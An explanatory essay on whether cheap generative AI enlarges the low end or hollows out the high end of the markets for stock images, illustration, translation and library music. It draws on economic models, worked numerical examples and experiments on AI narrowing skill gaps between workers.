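# Does cheap AI work enlarge the low end of a market or hollow out the high end?

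## Market tiers and how growth or loss would show up

Generative AI systems produce images, translations and music from a short written instruction, and each extra piece costs the user almost nothing. People have long sold such work for anywhere from a few cents to many thousands of dollars. When a passable version is nearly free, people who never bought any may start to use it, and people who used to pay a professional may stop. Researchers have tried to measure both effects, but their results often look contradictory, partly because they count different things.

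A small restaurant that has never paid for an illustration uses an image generator to make a drawing for its menu. An illustrator would have charged a few hundred dollars, which the owner would never have spent. This is *market expansion*, a purchase by a buyer who would have bought nothing at the old price, and no illustrator loses work. A magazine that used to commission an illustrator for each long feature now uses the same software instead. This is substitution, because the generated image replaces a well-paid job. A count of generated images would include both without distinguishing between them.

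MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth* uses "nonconsumption" for situations like the restaurant's, where people can't use a product because it costs too much or is too complicated. It treats winning over such people as a different strategy from attacking an established business at its low end, but a cheap image generator can do both at once.

Real cases are less clear than the invented one. In *AI is killing folk graphic design*, Foley (2026) showed AI-generated food pictures on real restaurant menus and asked whether the days of bad Photoshop could return. If those restaurants used to make their own clumsy pictures, the generator mostly replaced the owners' own work, which is neither a new use of pictures nor a loss to professional illustrators. The magazine example also has a real counterpart, the Polish online magazine Fathers.pl. According to *Zbrzydzenie. Apostoł piękna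 w swoim magazynie dawał brzydkie grafiki AI*, a November 2026 article in the media trade magazine Press, the editor Filip Springer illustrated articles with the image generator Midjourney until illustrators protested and he promised to stop. But Springer also said he had used it only when he could not get a suitable photograph, so by his account any lost sale was a photographer's.

*Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) notes that online publications had already largely moved away from freelance artists, towards stock photographs and embedded social-media posts. AI images seem to be rare so far on covers, the most visible commissions. DW's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet* found only a handful of newsrooms that had put a synthetic image on one. Whether an AI picture counts as growth or loss therefore depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done. Sales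 records seldom include this information, so researchers have to infer it from which parts of a market grow and which shrink.

### Four ways to sort a market

A *tier* is a layer of a market that differs from the others in price and in how much the buyer loses if the work is bad. The *low tier* is cheap, quick, interchangeable work for people who need something passable. The *high tier* is expensive work that people buy for its quality, its maker's name or someone's accountability for it. Price and stakes usually rise together, but translating a medicine's dosage label is a tiny job in which a mistake can kill someone.

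Few datasets record both, so studies sort by whatever they have. Some sort by price, such as the fee for a licence or the rate per word.

Other studies sort work by project size. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report from OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that clients' posted budgets for fixed-price projects were about 52 percent larger when the work involved AI. That figure compares postings from the same month and category of work. It doesn't show how budgets changed over time or how much clients actually paid.

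A third group of studies sorts by worker skill, usually measured by platform ratings or a record of past jobs. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) relies on this kind of evidence when it states that top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest. Some researchers combine measures, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes work that separates both short jobs from long ones and novices from skilled workers.

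Stakes for the buyer are the hardest to observe, and the available proxies are loose. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), grades tasks on four dimensions: the knowledge they need, how clear the goal is, how far they depend on other tasks and how much context they require. It classes a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of these. This captures difficulty more than stakes. A surreal magazine cover may be very hard to draw even though it does no harm if it fails, and an easy task such as writing a dosage label is dangerous to get wrong.

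Sorting by worker and sorting by project can give opposite answers about the same market. Suppose top-rated illustrators on a platform charge $80 an hour and ordinary ones $40. After image generators arrive, the top-rated can get only $50 while the ordinary rate stays the same, so their premium falls from $40 to $10. In the same year, the number of projects worth more than $5,000 doubles from 100 to 200, because clients now ask one supplier for a whole campaign with drawings, animation and video. A researcher who sorts by worker would report that the high tier lost most of its premium, while one who sorts by project would report that it doubled in size. Both would be correct, and the large projects may not go to the illustrators who lost their premium.

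### How the four markets were layered before 2022

Stock images are ready-made pictures that customers license instead of commissioning. Traditional agencies charged several hundred to several thousand dollars for one. Microstock sites, which took pictures from amateurs over the internet, charged between about 20 cents and $10. Getty Images' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2022, describes three tiers, each with its own brand. Much of what customers got when they paid more was legal protection. The Getty Images brand sold to large enterprises and offered account managers, help with research and rights, legal protection tailored to the customer, and photographers on assignment. iStock sold to small and medium-sized businesses on standard terms. Unsplash offered free or very cheap pictures with little or no indemnification (a promise to cover the customer if someone sued over the image).

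Two other facts in the filing affect how to read sales figures for stock images. Annual subscriptions brought in about half of the company's revenue, and a customer on an unlimited plan can download twice as many pictures for the same price, so the number of downloads can change without a change in spending. Editorial pictures of news, sport and entertainment brought in 35.2 percent of revenue, and generated images are a poor substitute for these because the buyer wants a record of something that happened.

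Illustration had a smaller top tier, in which an art director at a magazine, newspaper or website invites a particular illustrator to interpret an idea within set specifications. Kramer, who was an intern at *The Atlantic* in 2009, writes in *Editorial illustration* that illustrating for the magazine is one of the very best such jobs still left. In the middle tier, businesses and private buyers found freelancers online, often by posting a brief with a budget and waiting for offers. At the bottom, stock illustrations sold on much the same terms as stock photographs.

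In translation, the high tier was work for which a named person was responsible: literary translation, contracts, patents, medical documents, and certified translations for courts and public authorities. Agencies handled a broad middle tier of manuals, websites and business correspondence, and commonly paid translators by the word. At the low end, free web services had offered rough machine translation since the late 1990s, and neural networks made it much better from about 2016. Agencies were also buying *post-editing*, in which a person corrects machine-translated text, usually at a lower rate per word than translation. A study that starts in late 2022 therefore measures the effect of newer AI tools on a market that older ones had already changed.

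A *music library* is a catalogue of ready-made tracks that film-makers, advertisers, broadcasters and game studios license. De Wolfe Music set up the first in 1927, when sound came to film. Composers typically write for libraries as work for hire, so the library owns the copyright and can license a track without asking anyone. Library tracks were already the cheap option for buyers, who might not be able to afford a specially composed score. A well-known song could cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Libraries also had their own tiers, from tracks that a broadcaster licensed for a particular programme down to flat-fee subscriptions for people who make online videos. If AI music took work from composers of commissioned scores, a library's accounts would not show it.

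### Four outcomes and what each predicts

Cheap AI work could change such a market in at least four ways. Market expansion would show up as *low-tier growth*, in which new buyers enter the low tier while the high tier stays the same. *High-tier loss* is a fall in paid work, pay or the number of workers in the high tier, and it is called *hollowing out* if it lasts. In *commoditization*, buyers start to treat workers as interchangeable and choose more on price and less on skill. In an *up-market shift*, small jobs disappear from a platform while large projects hold steady or grow.

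The table shows what each outcome would look like if it happened alone. The columns for units, prices and spending cover work made by people or machines; the last two cover people only.

| Outcome | Units sold | Prices | Total spending | Human earnings | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-tier growth | Up sharply in the low tier | Down in the low tier | Up if volume outruns the price cut | Steady in the high tier, uncertain in the low | Steady in the high tier, uncertain in the low |
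| High-tier loss | Down in the high tier | Flat or down in the high tier | Down in the high tier | Down in the high tier | Down in the high tier, often after a delay |
| Commoditization | Flat or up | Down, most for the best workers | Could go either way | Down per worker, most at the top | Flat or up |
| Up-market shift | Down, as small jobs vanish | Up on average | Down by less than units, or up | Up for those who win large projects, down for those who lived on small ones | Down, mostly among beginners |

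Units sold are weak evidence by themselves. If a magazine replaces one commissioned drawing with ten generated pictures, the high tier loses a job, but the total rises just as it would if the low tier had grown. Spending is a better measure, but it can hold steady while the money moves from illustrators to software companies. Human earnings, split by tier, come closest to showing which end of the market has changed, but companies publish these figures least.

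The last two columns can move in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026), attributes this to which of an occupation's tasks are automated. When automation takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. When it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work and pay tends to fall. Their paper *Expertise* sets out the formal model. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives the example of the taxi trade, where satellite navigation made drivers' knowledge of the streets nearly worthless, so wages fell and the number of drivers rose. This is commoditization, but it would look like growth to anyone who counted only the drivers. An up-market shift resembles the opposite case, with fewer workers and better pay for those who stay.

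A rise in average price is weak evidence of an up-market shift, because the average also rises when a market only loses small jobs. Suppose a platform has 80 jobs at $50 and 20 at $1,000, so the average job pays $240 and clients spend $24,000 in all. If clients start generating pictures themselves and 60 of the small jobs vanish, the average rises to $525 even though total spending falls to $21,000 and no client pays more for any job. This is a *composition effect*, a change in an average caused by who remains in the group rather than by any change in their behaviour. Growth in the number of large projects, or in the money spent on them, would be evidence of a shift towards bigger work.

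The outcomes can also overlap. Within a year, restaurants may start using pictures, magazines may stop commissioning them, and clients may stop paying the remaining illustrators extra for a good track record.

### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

Demand for freelance work also moves with interest rates, advertising budgets and the aftermath of the pandemic, so a fall after the release of an AI tool proves little. Many studies deal with this by *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) has an unusually clean set-up for it. An AI model that could draw only in the anime style leaked without warning, and the paper uses 197,068 records from a Chinese art-outsourcing platform, dated January 2022 to February 2023,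 to compare anime orders with orders for other kinds of artwork. With invented weekly figures the calculation runs like this:

- Anime: 1,000 orders before the leak, 700 after, a change of −300.
- Other artwork: 500 orders before, 450 after, a change of −50.

The estimated effect is −300 − (−50) = −250 orders a week. This method depends on the assumption that, without the leak, anime orders would have followed the same trend as orders in the comparison group, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. The figures above assume that both groups would have lost the same *number* of orders. If they would instead have lost the same *percentage*, anime would have fallen by a tenth to 900, and the estimated effect would be −200. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains that trends which are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another, so the choice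 of scale usually changes the estimate.

The method has two more weaknesses in markets like these. If anime artists who lose work start bidding for other jobs, pay falls in the comparison group too, so the method understates the damage to pay. A study of orders can also detect lost commissions but misses most of the market expansion, because a restaurant that generates its own menu pictures, for example, never places an order on any platform.

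When no leak singles out one style, researchers often pick the affected group by *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI tools could do or speed up. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) adopts its definition from an influential 2023 index, in which a task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. A high score does not mean that anyone has adopted the tools, lost work or taken a pay cut.

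The gap between possible and actual use is wide. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in adoption between occupations. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that the scores also quickly become less valid as the tools improve, yet Mouchel and colleagues point out that employment studies in 2026 still use scores from 2023. An outdated score can put an occupation that AI has since reached into the unaffected group. If AI is reducing demand there too, the difference between the two groups narrows and the study underestimates the effect.

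## What economic theory predicts

Economists have a simple model of *vertical differentiation*, in which everyone agrees which product is better but people differ in how much they will pay for it. Schmutzler, an economist at the University of Zurich, defines a market as vertically differentiated if all consumers would prefer the same product at equal prices. A skilled illustrator's drawing and a passable AI-generated one roughly fit this definition. The model doesn't cover buyers who like one artist's style better than another's, or who want human work for its own sake.

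Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) sets out a version that needs very little arithmetic. Each buyer buys at most one unit. A buyer's taste, *t*, is how much money an extra unit of quality is worth to that buyer, so a product of quality *q* gives a gain of *t* × *q* minus its price. The buyer picks the product with the largest gain, or buys nothing if every gain would be negative. For a business, *t* mostly reflects the stakes, so it is low for a restaurant decorating its menu and high for a drug company translating a dosage label.

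### A worked example

Suppose potential buyers' taste for quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The high tier offers quality 10 at a price of 6, and the low tier offers quality 4 at a price of 2.

- The low tier beats buying nothing if 4*t* − 2 > 0, so for tastes above 0.5.
- The high tier beats the low tier if 10*t* − 6 > 4*t* − 2, so for tastes above 0.667.

Half of the potential buyers therefore buy nothing, 16.7 percent buy from the low tier, and 33.3 percent buy from the high tier. Average spending per potential buyer is 0.167 × 2 + 0.333 × 6 = 2.33.

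Now AI cuts the low tier's price to 0.4, while its quality stays at 4 and the high tier's price stays at 6. Buyers with tastes above 0.1 prefer the low tier to buying nothing, and only those with tastes above 0.933 prefer the high tier to the low tier. The low tier serves 83.3 percent of buyers, the high tier serves 6.7 percent, and average spending falls to 0.73.

A single price cut therefore expands the low tier and shrinks the high tier. The low tier gains 40 percentage points from people who used to buy nothing, which is market expansion, and 26.7 points from people who used to buy from the high tier. The share of people buying anything rises from 50 to 90 percent, but total spending falls sharply because high-tier spending drops from 2.00 to 0.40 while low-tier spending stays at 0.33. Buyers' average gain roughly doubles, from 0.83 to 1.63.

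How much the high tier loses depends on the assumption that tastes are evenly spread. The buyers who switch have tastes between 0.667 and 0.933. If a market had almost nobody in that range, for instance if it consisted of restaurants with tastes near 0.2 and drug companies with tastes far above 1, the same price cut would bring in new customers and the high tier would lose almost nothing. The model doesn't show which kind of market translation or illustration is.

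### What happens as AI improves

Take a buyer with a taste of 3, well above the range in the example. The high tier gives this buyer a gain of 3 × 10 − 6 = 24. At a price of 0.4, the cheap product gives:

- 3 × 4 − 0.4 = 11.6 if its quality is 4, so the buyer stays with the high tier.
- 3 × 7 − 0.4 = 20.6 if its quality is 7, so the buyer still stays.
- 3 × 9 − 0.4 = 26.6 if its quality is 9, so the buyer leaves.

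The buyer switches at a quality of about 8.1. Until then, the buyer's purchases don't change at all, even though the cheap product's quality has doubled. A study of such buyers at quality 7 would correctly find no loss of high-tier work, but that finding would be a bad guide to what happens at quality 9. Qiao, Rui and Xiong's argument about freelancers has a similar turning point, past which better AI hurts workers instead of helping them.

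A buyer leaves when taste multiplied by the quality gap is smaller than the price gap, so less demanding buyers leave first. With prices of 6 and 0.4, the last buyer to leave in the original range, at taste 1, does so when the cheap product's quality reaches 4.4, while a buyer with a taste of 10 stays until it reaches 9.4. The high tier can therefore lose its less demanding buyers years before it loses its most demanding ones.

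The prediction depends heavily on what "quality" includes, though. If part of the high tier's 10 is a translator's legal responsibility for a certified document, an AI system could write flawless sentences and still not reach 9 for a buyer who needs that responsibility. Improving how the work looks or reads would then raise the quality of menu pictures a lot but that of certified translations hardly at all.

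### When high-tier sellers respond

High-tier sellers would cut their price of 6 as customers left. Suppose the high tier is a single seller that spends 4 to make each piece. Its most profitable price is half the sum of the quality gap, the low tier's price and its own cost per piece. Before AI, that was (6 + 2 + 4) / 2 = 6, the price in the example. Once the low tier's price falls to 0.4, the high-tier seller's most profitable price is 5.2. If that seller also uses AI and its cost falls from 4 to 1, its most profitable price is 3.7.

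| Case | Low-tier price | High-tier price | Buy low tier | Buy high tier | Spent on high tier | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.00 | 6.00 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Cheap product gets cheaper | 0.40 | 6.00 | 83.3% | 6.7% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| High tier cuts its price | 0.40 | 5.20 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| High tier also uses AI | 0.40 | 3.70 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 1.67 | 1.85 |

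The high-tier seller can win back some customers by cutting its price, but it can't go below its cost. With the price cut to cost, the high tier loses its last buyer in the original range when the cheap product reaches quality 6.4, instead of 4.4 without the cut. If AI assistance lowers the seller's cost to 1, that point moves to 9.4. Similarly, when the cheap work has quality 9, the buyer with a taste of 3 would pay at most 3.4 for the better product. A seller with a cost of 4 can't accept that price, but a seller with a cost of 1 can.

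Professionals might use AI to do better work rather than cheaper work. If the high tier raised its quality from 10 to 13 and kept its price at 6, it would serve 37.8 percent of buyers, more than before AI. In *Better Product at Same Cost, Lower Sales and Lower Welfare*, Balan and Deltas (2012) study a similar market, where one high-quality firm faces many competing low-quality suppliers. They find that the firm can sell less after improving its product, because it raises its price. In this example, that would happen only if the high-tier seller's cost were below 0.4, which is unlikely for anyone who still spends hours on the work.

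Mussa and Rosen show that a monopolist selling both a cheap and an expensive version makes the cheap one worse than it would be under competition, or drops it, because a good cheap version limits what keen buyers will pay for the expensive one. Getty Images, with three brands at three levels, had some of this control over its own catalogue, but neither Getty nor any illustrator can make somebody else's image generator worse.

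*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models firms that choose their quality before they set prices. Firms with nearly identical products would undercut each other until nobody made a profit, so they choose different qualities. Professionals therefore have a reason to move away from the generator's quality level as it rises, towards work it does badly. Whether there is enough of that work for all of them depends on demand.

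### Cheaper experts and the elasticity of demand

In the optimistic account, AI lowers experts' costs, they charge less, and clients order so much more that experts end up with more work. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) uses "pro-worker" for technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. But a tool can make each hour of work more valuable and still reduce the number of hours that clients buy.

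The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. A lower price increases total spending if the elasticity is above one and reduces it if the elasticity is below one. Similarly, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that lower prices can raise employment if consumers respond by buying much more, either of the same product or in other sectors.

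The elasticity of demand in one tier can be a misleading guide to the whole market. In the worked example, the low tier's price fell to a fifth of its earlier level and its sales rose fivefold, so spending in that tier held steady and its elasticity was about one. But many of those sales were to buyers who had switched from the high tier, and spending in the whole market fell by more than two thirds.

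Spending on the high tier can also rise while the amount of work falls. Suppose the high-tier seller's only cost is working time. Multiplying the share of buyers by the time per piece gives 1.33 units of work before AI, 0.80 after the price cut and 0.45 once the seller uses AI. When the seller starts using AI, it sells more than twice as many pieces and spending on the high tier rises by about 60 percent, so demand is elastic. Hours still fall because each piece now takes a quarter of the time, and sales would have had to quadruple to keep hours the same. The seller cuts its price by only 29 percent, keeping part of the saving. Its profit is 1.22, against 0.67 before AI, with about a third of the original hours, so a design agency could become more profitable while needing far fewer designers.

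Experts gain work this way only if AI cuts their costs, they pass most of the saving on to buyers, and buyers respond by purchasing much more. It would count against this explanation if experts in a market adopted AI and lowered their prices, but total spending on their work fell. If spending rises but paid hours fall, the explanation is right that sales would increase but wrong that employment would too.

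### Superstars

Sherwin Rosen, who also co-wrote the 1978 model, explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why small differences in talent can produce huge differences in income. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since hearing several mediocre singers doesn't add up to hearing one outstanding one. Second, some technologies let one person serve a very large audience at little extra cost.

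Suppose two composers write music of quality 10 and 9, and each of 1,000 buyers will pay $1 per unit of quality. If every buyer needs a separate piece and each composer has time to write only ten, both are fully booked, and the better one can charge $1 more per piece, earning $10 more in total. If buyers can license copies of one track, the same difference in quality lets the better composer charge just under $1, sell to all 1,000 buyers and earn nearly $1,000, while the other earns nothing.

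Stock images and library music were already sold as copies before generative AI. AI could let commissioned work reach more buyers too, because an illustrator who finishes drawings in a tenth of the time can take on ten times as many clients. The best-known people would then gain at the expense of those in the middle of the market, but only if their work stays better than the alternatives. If a generator offers music of quality 9.5 for almost nothing, the better composer, whose quality is 10, has to cut their price from 1 to 0.5. If the generator reaches quality 10, that price falls to almost zero.

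The theory also assumes that buyers can tell who is best. A fall in the top earners' share of income would be evidence against the theory if it happened in a market where they can easily serve more customers. A rise would be only weak support, because their share also goes up if AI takes the cheap jobs and the top earners win no new clients. To see superstar effects, researchers would need to find customers moving from middling professionals to famous ones.

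### Which part of the job the machine takes

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* models who is qualified to do the work. In the model, a worker can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in it must do all the tasks that machines don't. The model also assumes that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above one, so greater productivity alone never reduces pay.

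If automation starts with the easiest expert tasks and works upwards, it at first helps skilled workers, who get more done and earn more. When it takes over the hardest task in the occupation, the barrier to entry disappears, so pay drops suddenly and newcomers arrive. Like the buyer with a taste of 3, skilled workers in this model can infer little from a long run of good years about how the next improvement will affect them.

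Autor and Thompson tested the prediction on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept counting and stocking. Their numbers rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

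This is good evidence that the same technology can push two similar occupations in opposite directions. But it covers four decades of ordinary computing, and to apply it to image generators, researchers have to decide which part of an illustrator's job is the expert part. If the expert part is drawing, a generator removes it, and the theory predicts more illustrators on lower pay. If the expert part is working out what picture an article needs, a generator removes the easier part, and the theory predicts fewer illustrators on higher pay. Researchers have to decide this before they look at the pay data, because otherwise either result would seem to confirm the theory.

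The assumption about bundles also fits staff jobs better than freelance work. On a platform, a client can generate a picture with AI and hire someone for an hour to fix the hands.

A fall in both pay and the number of workers would count against the theory if the occupation's expertise had changed and it hadn't simply lost tasks. *Expertise* treats a loss of tasks as a separate force that shrinks employment, as a fall in demand does. It also concedes that the accounting clerks' decline could instead have happened because they became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

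### Commoditized workers

Pay can also fall when no machine takes over any task. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model technology that makes it matter less who does the job. Their examples come from fast food, warehouses and call centres, where staff follow a screen or a script, and the paper isn't specifically about AI. In their model a job's output is

*z*<sup>*s*</sup> × *ω*<sup>1−*s*</sup>

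where *z* is the quality of the firm's technology, *ω* (omega) is the worker's own know-how for that job, and *s* is the share of tasks that the firm has standardized. Take two workers, one with four times the know-how of the other. With nothing standardized, the better one produces four times as much. With half the tasks standardized the better one produces twice as much, and with 90 percent only about 15 percent more.

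At that point the firm can fill a vacancy quickly with almost anyone, so it has less reason to offer good pay, and wages fall even though output per worker rises. Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to US data on employment and pay across firms of all sizes in the early 1980s. They then let firms pay to standardize more, and set the cost so that the share of employment in firms with at least 10,000 employees grows as much as it did between 1980 and 2023. In the model, these largest firms raise *s* from 0.5 to about 0.63, while smaller ones hardly change it. Output per worker at the largest firms rises by more than 25 percent, and their wages fall by about 8 percent.

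The result holds only if employers have some power over wages and jobs last, so that a vacant post keeps its value until someone fills it. If unfilled vacancies lose their value in the model, output per worker falls and workers' share of it rises, the reverse of the main findings. A weekly cartoon slot in a magazine is a lasting job in this sense, but a single menu illustration isn't. A freelance platform with thousands of small clients is also very different from a labour market dominated by a few giant employers. The exact mechanism may therefore not apply to much of the work in these four markets, even if clients there start to treat workers as interchangeable.

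Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, notes that the paper has no direct evidence of growing standardization, and that better working conditions or closer monitoring of staff could also explain why large firms' wage advantage has shrunk. Kim suggests checking whether more standardized firms fill vacancies faster and have higher staff turnover. If they don't fill vacancies faster, or if their pay keeps up with output per worker, that would count against the theory. Comparing pay with output would also help distinguish the theory from Autor and Thompson's account, since both can predict more workers on lower pay.

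Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, test the broader idea with Upwork contracts. They examine whether, after the release of ChatGPT, freelancers' skills and track records predicted hiring less well in AI-exposed categories, and whether price predicted it better. Greater weight on price could also mean that clients had begun to treat a high rate as a sign of quality, so they also check whether work moved to cheaper freelancers and whether strong profiles lost some of their advantage, as commoditization predicts. The opposite changes would count against it. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in how clients judge workers from a change in the kinds of jobs clients post.

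## Experiments on skill gaps and on the premium for human work

The idea that AI will make clients treat workers as interchangeable draws heavily on experiments in which AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. Siddiq and Zhang cite several of these experiments before looking for the effect in hiring data. If AI brings weak workers close to strong ones, clients have less reason to pay for skill. The high tier could still be safe if buyers would pay more for a picture, story or song simply because a person made it. A separate group of experiments tests this. Most studies across the two groups measure quality, speed or liking, and few measure what anyone pays.

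### Trials in which weaker workers gained most

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial from early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and consultants. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group each writer was in. The ChatGPT group took 40 percent less time, and its grades were 18 percent higher.

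Without ChatGPT, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second. The correlation between the two grades was 0.41, where 1 would mean that the first grade predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it predicted nothing. In the ChatGPT group, the correlation was only 0.14. People in that group with low first grades gained one or two points, while those with high first grades kept their grade and saved about ten minutes.

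Much of this levelling happened because people handed in text ChatGPT had written. A third of the ChatGPT group submitted its first draft unedited, and most of those who edited spent no more than two minutes on it. Their grades were no higher than raw ChatGPT output received. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI turns poor writers into good ones, and a client who was happy with such text could get it without hiring a writer.

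*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Some of the improvement came from what the agents had learned, because they still did better than before when the software broke down. The study had no data on wages or on whom the company hired afterwards.

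*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about one percent of applicants. About half of them did up to 18 short tasks on launching a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Graders gave work done without AI an average of 4.38 out of 10, and work done with GPT-4 an average of 5.68. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports a gain of 31 percent for consultants who had done worse on an earlier task and 11 percent for those who had done better. Other papers still quote older figures of 43 and 17 percent.

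This comparison is between the AI users' scores and their own earlier ones, so luck probably exaggerates the difference. Someone who did unusually badly the first time would tend to improve the second time even without AI. Noy and Zhang's result doesn't have this problem because they compared the ChatGPT group with a control group.

Later trials found a similar pattern, with some losses at the top. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 customer-service agents. Weaker agents' customer ratings rose. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back within three days with the same problem. These agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the tool, so it may have disrupted a routine that already worked. All 5,940 agents had been in the job for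 less than a year, so the top fifth were good beginners rather than experts.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compared people with more and less education. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina wrote a reply to an imaginary boss about a business problem. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). With AI, the gap was 0.139. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI, and the gap among those who had used it earlier was 0.200.

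### When the user has to judge the output

The remaining 373 consultants in the Boston trial worked on a brand-strategy case. Solving it required combining spreadsheet data with hints in interview notes, and the researchers chose the case because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

| Condition | Correct answers | Average coherence rating |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.90 |
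| GPT-4 with training in how to prompt it | 60% | 7.33 |

AI users were wrong more often, yet their answers scored higher for coherence. A client who judged the advice by how well it read would have preferred the worse advice. Current models might well solve this case, but consultants would have the same problem with any task that a current model gets wrong convincingly.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a rule for when AI narrows skill gaps. Gaps narrowed in trials where the system supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. Results were worse, or gaps widened, where users had to decide for themselves what to accept. In one such trial, small-business owners in Kenya received open-ended advice from an AI assistant. Cruces and colleagues report that the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost, with no significant average effect. They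 also cite data on more than 160,000 software developers, in which experienced developers got most of the benefit, and a university debating competition in which the more able debaters gained more.

If the rule is right, the effect on a market depends on whether buyers can check the work they get. A restaurant owner can see whether a picture of a pizza looks right, but a company that orders a dosage label in Hindi usually has nobody who can read it, so it needs a translator it can trust.

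### Trials in writing, images and translation

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI lets people do another occupation's work. Employees of a British financial company planned an article for its website and then wrote it, some with AI and some without. According to Fortune (2026), the participants were web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, marketing specialists who usually didn't, and data scientists and software developers. With AI, the marketing specialists closed more of the gap with the web analysts than the data scientists and developers did. AI also helped more with planning than with writing.

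This result counts against the hopeful view that an illustrator's expertise lies in working out what picture an article needs. In this trial, outsiders could plan with AI's help, but their finished work still showed that they were outsiders. The experiment was small, though. *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts*, on bobmorris.biz, gives the total as 78 people, or about 13 in each combination of occupation and AI access if the split was even.

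The effect of AI on skilled work also depends on how people use it. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an experiment that used AI either as a "ghostwriter" that produced drafts or as a "sounding board" that gave feedback. Drafts lowered the quality of skilled creatives' work, apparently because the creatives stuck too closely to them. Feedback helped weaker writers and didn't harm experts. Their review also covers research in which AI help made texts more enjoyable, especially those by less creative writers, but also more alike. Graders who score one text at a time can't penalize that similarity, but a magazine that pays for a distinctive look probably would.

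*Expertise elevates AI usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared professional artists with untrained people at using an image generator, both to copy pictures accurately and to produce unusual ideas. The artists did better at both, but the others were "only a small step behind". The study measured the gap that remains when everyone uses AI, not how much AI has narrowed it, though few people would expect such a small gap if both groups drew by hand. An illustrator at work can also repaint the parts that the generator gets wrong, which most clients can't.

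*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for one of the four markets. Merali recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance platforms Freelancer and Fiverr to translate short business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, either alone or with one of 13 AI models. Translators with a model took 31 percent less time. Their average grade was 4.71 out of 7, against 4.51 for those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

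Merali also compared models trained with different amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase cut the time per task by 21.1 percent for slower translators and by 4.9 percent for faster ones. If a slow translator takes 12 minutes and a fast one takes 8, a model trained with ten times as much computing power would cut their times to about 9.5 and 7.6 minutes, shrinking the gap from 4 minutes to less than 2.

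The trial counts a translator as "high-skill" if they finished an unaided first task faster than the median. A careful translator could be counted as low-skill, so the result is little evidence of whether the best translations kept their lead in quality. Earnings per minute rose by 16.1 percent with each tenfold increase, but the experiment paid a fixed fee and bonus per task, whereas an agency that knows the work now takes less time can offer less for it.

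### From grades to prices

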